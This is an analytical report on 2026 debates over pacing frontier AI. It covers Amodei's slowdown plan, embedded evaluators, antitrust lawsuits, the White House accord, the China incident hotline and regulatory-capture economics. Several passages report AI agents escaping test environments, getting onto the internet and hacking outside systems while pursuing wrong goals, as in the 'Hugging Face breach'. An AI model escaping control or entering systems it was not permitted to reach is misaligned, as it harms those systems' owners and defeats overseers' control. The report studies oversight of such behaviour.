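Pressure from employees was rising too. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July statement, resigned days before the essay appeared. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that he accused the leading companies on social media of gambling with people's lives. He said the people building AI earnestly believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted in Trent, 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*). Evan Hubinger, who leads a team testing alignment at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put his own estimate of the risk above 10 per cent within ten years.

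Hubinger's number is a personal judgement, like Amodei's 25 per cent, and neither man's post proves that the danger is that large. But Coxon gave up his job to make the accusation, and Hubinger agreed with it while still working at Anthropic. Both actions would be odd if management had simply invented the fear for customers and regulators.

### What a slowdown would be for

Amodei argued that a slowdown made sense in 2026, though it hadn't in 2023, because researchers could now make good use of the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He wrote that studying how such models might escape control would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, so more time with them should produce useful knowledge. He thought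 that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

This argument is good when applied to alignment research but weaker when applied to government. During a pause in 2023, officials could have hired evaluators, agreed on reporting rules or worked out how to verify a later slowdown, none of which required a model capable of deception. Three years later, "Pacing the Frontier" said the world lacked most of these tools.

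Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and he wanted outsiders to confirm that they had. He did not want companies to stop training models. He proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order.

Amodei began by proposing embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with employee-like access to a lab. They would come from an organisation such as METR, which investigated the Hugging Face breach. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models and how the finished models behaved. Amodei considered the evaluators essential to any later agreement, because rivals have no reason to trust an unverifiable promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for anyone else, and he called on governments to require the same of other frontier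 companies.

Next he wanted frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". This is the part of the plan that would slow frontier development. He acknowledged that some of this coordination was legally difficult and would need government support.

The final step was for the United States and other democracies to seek whatever agreement they could with authoritarian governments. Amodei was cautious here because compliance would be hard to verify. Without such an agreement, American companies could slow down safely only while they kept their lead, and they seemed to have already lost it in hacking. An extra year or two would therefore probably require China's cooperation, which Amodei had less power to bring about than any other part of the plan.

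### What the other leaders accepted

Altman replied on X the same day, in a post that Reece (2026) reproduces in *Pacing the frontier*. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote. He committed OpenAI to Amodei's first step by promising that it would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, but he did not commit it to a shared limit on progress. Two days later, in his post on the two dangers, he wrote that OpenAI would not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption.

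OpenAI had also taken steps that did not depend on a rival doing the same. It had paused its largest training run after the breach, and in the week before Amodei's essay it delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards, Gibson reported.

Musk wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his view that AGI is more dangerous to humanity than nuclear weapons. In his reply, he did not promise to admit evaluators or slow down his own company, by then called SpaceXAI. Hassabis also agreed that day, though more cautiously. In July he had proposed that an industry body review models before release, which would not by itself limit how fast the labs improve them.

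The four men agreed that AI was moving too fast, but only Amodei had set out a plan for slowing the whole industry. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane of OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. His statement soon became evidence in court.

### The antitrust problem

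Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide on its own to improve its products more slowly, but if rivals agree to do so, their customers may get worse products than competition would have given them, which is the kind of harm the law exists to prevent.

Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe structures. The court reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, so a defendant could not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. An AI lab that defended a joint slowdown by arguing that racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument. Sharing safety test results is probably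 easier to defend, because it need not make anyone's product worse.

The uncertainty can discourage cooperation even where a court might allow it. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from working together on safety even when doing so is demonstrably beneficial.

Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them, with a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety discussions. Antitrust officials can say they do not intend to prosecute, but customers can still sue under the Sherman Act and win three times their losses. Secure protection from both prosecution and private lawsuits would have to come from Congress.

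On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a class action in California against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. According to Stan, their complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request for a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one proves they intended to go ahead anyway.

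The plaintiffs argue that the law forbids the "shortcut" of replacing individual accountability with collective restraint, according to the Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They do not claim that the companies' fears are fake or object to any company slowing down by itself. To win, they would have to show that the companies made an agreement. Four executives publicly sharing an opinion is not obviously an agreement, and no company had accepted a specific limit on its progress.

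Other critics thought the labs' request for an antitrust exemption was a pretext. Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), published by the conservative Patriot Post, included a demand that the labs stop pretending they needed the law suspended so they could "form a cartel". A broad exemption would be dangerous, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to improve their models could easily start discussing prices too. But the lawsuit shows that the labs faced a real legal risk, whatever other reasons they had for wanting protection.

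### The replies from Washington and Nvidia

Trump resisted calls for a slowdown and lashed out at Anthropic in the two days after the essay appeared, according to *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026). On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Four heads of frontier labs had just told the public that the danger was serious. Despite Trump's initial dismissal, the labs signed an accord at the White House two weeks later.

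David Sacks objected more carefully, arguing that companies worried about their own models could slow down voluntarily, without an antitrust waiver or a government approval regime. This is a fair challenge to any executive who describes a danger and then asks someone else to prevent it. OpenAI's paused training run and delayed launch show that a lab can take some steps on its own.

It does not solve the problem that the July signatories described, though. Suppose each lab would prefer that all of them slow down, but would lose customers and researchers if it slowed down alone. Each then has a reason to keep going, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma. A lab may voluntarily accept a delay of a few weeks, but if it held back for a year while its rivals advanced, it might no longer be at the frontier, and its restraint would then protect nobody.

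Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued in January that constant talk of doom frightens people away from the investment that would make AI safer and more useful. If he is right, a slowdown would also delay improvements in safety. That is plausible for ordinary errors, which have often become rarer as models improved, but less convincing for the Hugging Face breach, where the problem was that capable agents pursued the wrong goals.

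Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont thought the labs were asking for too little. That September, he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill that would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason. Amodei and Altman wanted to approach very powerful AI more slowly, while Sanders wanted to forbid companies to build it. His bill would restrict the labs far more than anything they had endorsed, so their response to it is a stronger test of whether they would accept a binding limit.

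### Who would watch the labs

Amodei's second and third steps depended on a government whose president had just dismissed the danger. The companies could take the remaining step, admitting embedded evaluators, without anyone's permission, but critics doubted that it would achieve much.

Dave Karpf, a scholar of technology and politics, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race. Even if Amodei's concern was genuine, Karpf did not think the industry should police itself. In his newsletter, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock offering.

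Amodei cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Karpf's most practical criticism was that those supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. A bank also cannot dismiss its supervisors, whereas a lab that admits an evaluator voluntarily can presumably end the arrangement.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, raised the related problem of evaluators' independence. An evaluator that depends on a lab's goodwill for access has a reason to soften its findings, and staff who spend months inside a company may come to share its views. Giving evaluators legal powers doesn't entirely prevent this. Carmen Segarra, a former examiner whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had placed at Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded her colleagues. In the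 recordings, made public in 2014, they sounded reluctant to confront the bank.

Employee-like access would still be better than testing a finished model for a few weeks before launch. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have noticed weak controls before the Hugging Face breach, and they could tell rival labs whether the company was keeping its promises. Amodei also wanted the law to require such evaluators, which would answer part of Karpf's criticism, and in November he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Under September's voluntary arrangement, an evaluator could report a lab that broke its promises but could not fine it or stop a training run.

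## The White House accord of September 2026 and its aftermath

On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Two weeks earlier, Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. The accord is the closest thing to a direct government response to that month's warnings, but it is voluntary and imposes no legal duties.

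### The signatories and the four layers

According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Altman was giving the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023, did not sign.

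The accord's title is misleading because Trump signed an executive order the same day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The accord therefore concerns advanced AI in general, not only systems that surpass people at nearly everything, as *AISN #83* points out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The text fills a single page. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of its central passage, under which every company that trains and deploys frontier models should have "four layers of controls and audits":

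- Internal controls: the company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also keep its models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether colleagues fix the problems they reveal.
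- An independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

If a model under test gets onto the internet, as several did that summer, the monitoring should catch it and the internal team should find out why the barrier failed. The outside evaluator should then check the repair, and the directors should hear about the incident even if the managers would rather they didn't.

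Pichai compared this to the financial controls of large corporations, according to IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). The structure is much the same, but American law backs up the financial controls. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, executives of listed companies have had to certify their accounts and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. A public body inspects the auditors, who work to detailed accounting standards. Under the accord, the outside evaluator checks whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are meant to do, so a weak control that works as designed would pass.

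The same day, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI had people who noticed the danger, and its board had set up a safety committee in 2024. The story suggests that more layers of reporting would have helped only if someone who received the reports had been willing to delay the work.

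### What the accord leaves out

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models or requires it to publish what its evaluators find. The evaluator cannot stop a training run or a release. The text does not list automated AI research among the risks, although Amodei had given it as a main reason for slowing down. No layer addresses concentration of power, the other danger in Altman's post of 14 September.

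Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) pointed out that the signatories named no auditors, and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the promises.

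Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had promised to. They quote Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who doubted that it was wise to trust self-policing so much after that summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) collected harsher reactions. Shri Narayanan, also at the University of Southern California, however, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety.

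The accord could still become legally binding. Its signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering this. But Congress would have to act, and it was at an impasse. Duball writes that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, attended the White House meeting and told reporters that technology had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

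State law offers a quicker route. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a company that wrote the four layers into its framework could be fined up to $1 million for ignoring them. Laws against deceiving customers might also apply to a company that advertised an audit it never arranged. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the federal version, but Duball noticed that Trump left it off his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

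### How it compares with the September requests

Earlier that month, Amodei and Altman had each published a list of what they wanted. The accord gave them some of what they asked for on outside assessment and shared standards, but very little on the pace of AI development.

| | Amodei, 12 September | Altman, 12 and 14 September | The accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | Evaluators with employee-like access, which governments should require | The same access at OpenAI, and interest in independent auditors | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no stated level of access |
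| Shared standards | Common safety standards for companies in democracies | Industry standards for misalignment and monitoring | Regular meetings of the companies to set standards and best practices |
| Work before release | Enough time to align and safeguard each model | A safety case before major training runs | Monitoring during training, but no safety case beforehand |
| Pace | Shared limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Slower progress than a lab could otherwise make | Nothing |
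| Antitrust | A narrow waiver for safety talks | No need to wait for one | No waiver |
| Federal law | Needed for evaluators and for coordination | A welcome framework, but no reason to wait | Perhaps, "over time" |
| Other countries | Whatever agreement with China proves possible | The area where government help is most clearly needed | A separate agreement with China a week earlier |

Altman got more of what he wanted than Amodei, mainly because he had asked for less. Altman's post described what OpenAI would do by itself, and the accord likewise left the work to each company. Amodei's plan depended on the government requiring evaluators and making a joint slowdown legal, but the accord addressed these points only in a sentence about the future. Amodei signed anyway, but told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

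The accord may even have made the antitrust problem worse. On 18 September, customers sued four of the labs, alleging that they had agreed to slow down. Eleven days later, the same companies promised in writing to meet regularly about safety, but the accord did not protect those meetings from private lawsuits.

### Why the White House acted

Free Press Journal presents the meeting as a response to technology leaders' suggestions that the world slow frontier AI or risk losing control of it. Basu calls the accord Washington's response to an alarming run of AI safety failures. The accord's text partly supports both accounts.

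The incidents explain why the accord has a clause on models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways. The 2023 commitments had no such clause, and by late September Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such cases, as Mascellino notes. The president disliked talk of extinction, and the incidents also gave him a problem he could discuss without mentioning it.

The lab chiefs' influence is easier to see in the clause on training. On 14 September, Altman had complained that earlier safety frameworks dealt mainly with finished models, and the accord also covers models during training. But the hacking had happened in tests before release, so anyone who read the incident reports might have drawn the same lesson. The timing also suggests that the warnings mattered. OpenAI's breach had been public since July without prompting such a meeting, which came within three weeks of a very public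 call to slow down. That call started an argument about AI safety among the industry's best-known people, and Trump could end it, or appear to, by bringing them together. According to Basu, Trump found "a lot of commonality" at the meeting.

The midterm elections, five weeks away, gave Trump another reason. Rugaber and colleagues describe the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. Trump said there that the executives would help local schools or reduce energy costs near their data centres, neither of which the lab chiefs had requested. The centres had met opposition from voters of both parties, but he predicted that they would become "very popular".

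The administration's preference for company responsibility best explains why the accord was voluntary. The June executive order on testing had been voluntary too, and on the morning of the signing Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology. David Sacks, who had argued that worried companies should slow themselves down, wrote afterwards that they were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership. He treated the accord as the goal, although Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it a start.

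The warnings therefore probably helped bring about the meeting, and the incidents gave the two sides a problem they would both acknowledge. But Huang and Amodei disagreed so much about the danger that a text both could sign could not require much of either.

### The hotline with China

A few days before the accord, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. If a swarm of agents escaped from a lab in either country, officials could warn each other and perhaps avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. A channel like this does not limit what either country builds or allow inspections, so it falls well short of Altman's proposed counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could still help with Amodei's greatest worry, the difficulty of verifying what a rival is doing, if the two governments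 came to trust the information they exchanged.

On the day he signed the accord, Trump made clear that he did not want to go much further. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked, arguing that America was leading. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) contrasts his position with the progress at the summit. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei welcomed what he called an incident reporting hotline. At the start of December 2026, the hotline was still the only part of his international plan that the two governments had agreed to.

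### The Super Intelligence Force

When Trump signed the accord, he said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would soon name someone to oversee it. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (Clark, 2026), published on the conservative site RedState, describes the force's job as leading America's AI efforts, a much broader task than checking six companies' promises.

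As chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, Clayton oversaw the system of financial audits that Pichai compared to the accord. Bessent had passed on the complaint that led to the export controls on Anthropic's models in June. But a president cannot create new powers over companies by naming a task force. In December the task force could advise, coordinate and apply pressure, but any legal order to a lab still had to come from a department that Congress had given the authority.

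### Guardrails without regulation

Trump's language continued to soften. On 29 September he had refused to support calls for "guardrails". In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*, though he added that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management.

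The two remarks are consistent if companies are meant to build their own guardrails, which was also the idea behind the accord. Trump's view of the danger therefore seems to have changed more than his view of who should deal with it. He had called the whole subject a hoax, but by November he was asking for some precautions, though he had still not proposed a law to require them.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

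Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted a law that went much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine *Reason* objected that the bill's list of "precursor" traits would criminalise AI systems that people already use. The president's new official vocabulary also makes a ban on superintelligence sound like a ban on AI, which does not help the sponsors.

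The bill had not become law by early December, when Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again urged a pause and a ban, *Newsweek* reported. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Casar had already turned to a narrower goal in November, when he called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

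This narrower ban is closer to what the labs have said they fear. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he thought it possible to build AI safely. That position rules out the pause in the Sanders bill, but he also wanted the law to prevent full recursive self-improvement. His rejection of a pause is hard to reconcile with what his colleagues Jack Clark and Marina Favaro had written in June, that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did.

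### Amodei's five principles

That essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, contains what Amodei called an early outline of frontier AI legislation. Its five principles would require developers to assess risks, test their models and have them audited, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and regulate how fast the whole frontier advances.

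The requirements for assessments, audits and evaluators would give legal force to steps much like those in the accord. California's SB 53 already requires some risk assessment. The speed limits and pacing are harder because a regulator would need to measure how much of a lab's research is done by AI and how quickly its models are improving. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research is one speed limit that officials could check.

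Amodei bases his case for taking such steps before any law exists on a theory he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. At the beginning of December, the five principles were one executive's outline. There was no bill to enact them, and the president opposed robust regulation.

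### Whether the labs admitted evaluators

Embedded evaluators are a good test of this theory because Anthropic and OpenAI both promised on 12 September to admit them, and neither had to wait for a law or a rival to do so. Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with them, and wrote that the White House accord advocated similar steps across the industry. This overstates the accord, because a company could satisfy it with an auditor who visits once a year and reads documents the company selects, whereas an evaluator with an employee's access can also examine what the company did not select.

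OpenAI made the same promise within hours, as the theory predicts, but whether it has kept it is harder to judge. It had already let METR investigate the Hugging Face breach. On 9 October, ten days after Brockman signed the accord, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It told the Associated Press that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety, the AP reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it. The three wrote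 in a letter that they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The two accounts conflict less over what happened than over whether it was allowed. Telling METR something could breach a confidentiality policy and still be a normal part of working with an evaluator. OpenAI has secrets to protect, including methods that a competitor or a foreign government would want. But an employer that has promised outsiders employee-like access needs to tell its staff plainly what they may share. Either OpenAI had not done so or the three ignored what they were told, and outsiders don't have the evidence to say which.

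Whoever is right, the dispute could make evaluators less useful. Outsiders can learn only so much from documents and logs, and they often need staff to tell them where to look. Staff who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs may be more careful about what they tell evaluators. The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 may not reassure them, because those rules protect reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and responsible people inside the company, but not to an outside evaluator such as METR. A law on embedded evaluators would therefore need to protect the employees who talk to them, as well as guarantee the evaluators a place inside the company.

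### The lawsuit built on the warnings

On 12 November, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other non-profits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026).

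California's unfair competition law suits this purpose because it covers "unfair" conduct as well as conduct that breaks some other law, and a judge can order a company to stop. The executives' statements are useful because a company can hardly dismiss its own chief executive as an alarmist, and they make it difficult to argue that nobody could have foreseen a disaster. Companies have also put such warnings in formal documents. According to Basu, Anthropic wrote in its prospectus for investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

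The plaintiffs still have a difficult case. A warning that AI could end in catastrophe is not an admission that a particular model is unsafe, and Amodei has always said that the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI. Courts usually want evidence of an actual or imminent injury. Private plaintiffs under this law must generally show that they have lost money or property, and judges may think that legislators should decide whether to halt an industry.

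More conventional claims about past damage look stronger because they don't depend on a forecast about humanity's future. A separate lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law and argues that the agents' autonomy is no defence, Duball writes.

The labs are being sued both by their customers, who in September accused them of illegally agreeing to slow down, and by the non-profits, who in November accused them of illegally carrying on. A victory for Public Citizen would remove one obstacle that the labs complain about, because a court order would restrain all five companies at once without any agreement between them, though it would not restrain Chinese developers. Both groups of plaintiffs have shown executives that their public statements about danger can end up in a legal complaint, and company lawyers may advise them to make fewer.

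## Do the warnings serve the companies' commercial interests?

Neither of that autumn's lawsuits over the pace of AI development depends on the labs' fears being fake. Many commentators assume the fears are fake, or at least convenient. In the week after Amodei's September essay, conservative columnist Ann Coulter's *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* (2026) argued that AI companies benefit from alarmism. A day earlier, Doctorow's *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion from the left. Such accusations usually combine several claims that need different evidence.

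### Four charges

Some critics say the warnings are advertising. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the sociologist Alex Hanna make this case in *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that people who predict AI will save the world and people who predict it will end it both assume that the software is immensely powerful. A company that believes a model could outwit humanity will also believe it can process invoices. If this view is right, we would expect executives to talk about how capable their models are and play down failures that make the models look unreliable, and we would expect buyers or investors to pay more as a result.

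Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, makes a different charge. He told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large companies did not want to compete with open-source AI, so they were creating fear of human extinction. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei that month of attempting regulatory capture. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had written in June, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, that some AI executives stood to gain from a cartel of government-approved suppliers. If they are right, we would expect the labs to favour rules that burden small firms and open-weight developers more than the labs themselves, and to resist exemptions for either group.

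Timnit Gebru, who founded an independent AI research institute after leaving Google in a dispute over a paper on language models, thinks talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does. She, Bender and two co-authors made this argument in March 2023 in reply to the open letter calling for a six-month pause. Their examples included exploited workers, data taken en masse and a flood of synthetic media. If they are right, present harms will get less attention as warnings about the future get more, and companies will prefer rules for future models to rules for the products they sell now.

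The remaining charge is that the labs want government to take responsibility for a danger they are creating. In *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, Bolt (2026) reports that Sacks asked why the labs needed Washington's permission to slow down. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* quotes Vance making a similar point. A company trying to shift responsibility would keep racing while it called for rules, and point to the lack of rules if something went wrong. It would also want legal protection, since a developer that has met an official standard can tell a court that it took reasonable care. OpenAI's 2025 request for liability protection in return for voluntary testing fits this behavior well.

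Some of these charges could be true and others false. Warnings can serve as advertising or distraction just by making headlines, but they can't shut out rivals unless they lead to a law. A company trying to shift responsibility may even be content if Congress never acts.

### The economics of capture

The charge about rivals rests on decades-old economics. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler of the University of Chicago argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit, rejecting the assumption that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. He said politicians supply regulation in exchange for votes and money. An industry might want subsidies, limits on new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, or help in fixing prices. It tends to get what it wants because each company has a lot at stake, while each voter loses too little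 to bother learning about the issue.

American aviation is a standard example of regulatory capture. The columnist Erick Erickson recalled in The Alpena News in September 2026 that the Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new trunk carriers (airlines on the main routes) in 40 years. AI may be vulnerable to something similar. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, companies that know much more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands. Lawmakers who recognise their ignorance turn to experts, many of whom work for the dominant companies.

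However, Stigler's theory explains the licensing of barbers and other occupations better than it explains environmental rules or the approval of medicines, according to ProMarket (2021). Safety tests for frontier models resemble drug approval more than barbers' licences, since they are meant to detect a hazard before it reaches the public. Such tests could still put small developers at a disadvantage. Clinical trials are so expensive that small biotechnology firms often sell their drugs to large companies that can afford the trials.

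Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 how honest campaigners can help an industry. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays in the American South. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because legal shops were closed. The two groups did not need to conspire or even meet. Politicians could please both while citing only the Baptists' moral arguments.

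R Street, a free-market think tank, applies Yandle's theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading companies as the bootleggers. It notes that leadership at the frontier has alternated between five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. Companies facing that much competition have good reason to seek protection. R Street also accepts that such alliances need not be cynical, because people in an industry may share the campaigners' concerns. A lab chief who fears AI and would profit from regulating it fits both roles. The theory helps explain why a law passes, but it doesn't establish whether the activity being restricted is harmful.

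In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman asked when a dominant firm would gain from a measure that also raises its own costs. Suppose the firm keeps selling the same quantity, *q*. If the measure raises the market price by Δp and the firm's average cost by Δc, its profit changes by *q* × (Δp − Δc). The firm gains if the price rises by more than its average cost. This can happen when the measure burdens its rivals more, so that they charge more or sell less. The rivals do not have to go out of business, and the dominant firm does not have to lose money first, as it would if it sold below cost to drive them out.

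### An invented example

If a safety rule cost every developer the same $10 million a year for audits, security and lawyers, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue and 50% from one with $20 million.

| Invented case | Large firm pays | Share of its revenue | Small firm pays | Share of its revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule covers everyone | $10 million | 0.1% | $10 million | 50% |
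| Rule exempts small firms | $10 million | 0.1% | Nothing | 0% |

If the rule covers everyone, the small firm will probably close or sell itself. The cost is tiny for the large firm, but it won't necessarily profit. If it wins all of the small firm's $20 million in sales and makes 40 cents of profit on each dollar, it gains $8 million but has spent $10 million, so it is $2 million worse off. If the rule eliminates two such rivals, the large firm comes out $6 million ahead. It could also gain without new customers if weaker competition lets it raise prices by more than 0.1 per cent without losing sales.

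If small firms are exempt, the large firm pays $10 million and gets no advantage over the small one. The cost then weighs most on companies that have just outgrown the exemption. California and New York set the threshold at $500 million in revenue. At that size, $10 million is 2 per cent of revenue, twenty times the large firm's share, which would hurt a company but is unlikely to put it out of business.

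*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) also raises the concern that only large labs may be able to afford to comply. It suggests duties that grow with a model's capability, open-source tools that make compliance cheaper, supervised trials for start-ups, and grants for academic and non-profit developers.

Compliance also costs a company less if it already does what a rule requires. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects that he wants government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Such a rule would cost Anthropic little and a less careful competitor a lot, even if the competitor were just as large. An exemption for start-ups would not remove that advantage. But any company that takes precautions and then asks the law to require them of others gains the same advantage, and the public may well want those precautions required.

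Small-firm exemptions also do little for the biggest developers of open-weight models, which are too large to qualify and cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. If Ng's charge is right, companies that sell closed models should be trying to restrict open ones, and they had a good opportunity in July 2026. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with weights that anyone could download, had just reached frontier-level performance. Yet OpenAI and Google signed Jensen Huang's letter in support of open weights, which does not fit the charge. Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on advanced chips and distillation, which Chinese developers benefit from, but he did not support a blanket ban. His position partly fits the charge, since those controls would also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

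### What the companies have paid for

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled in 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them, according to figures cited by Wei and colleagues. Public Citizen has since found that one in four federal lobbyists works on AI, according to a report listed in the references of *The Closing Window* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from less than $2 million and less than $1 million respectively in 2024. Meta reported more than $26 million, though it lobbies on much besides AI. Meta's leaders have warned about losing control far less than Altman or Amodei have, so a company does not need to predict catastrophe to buy influence.

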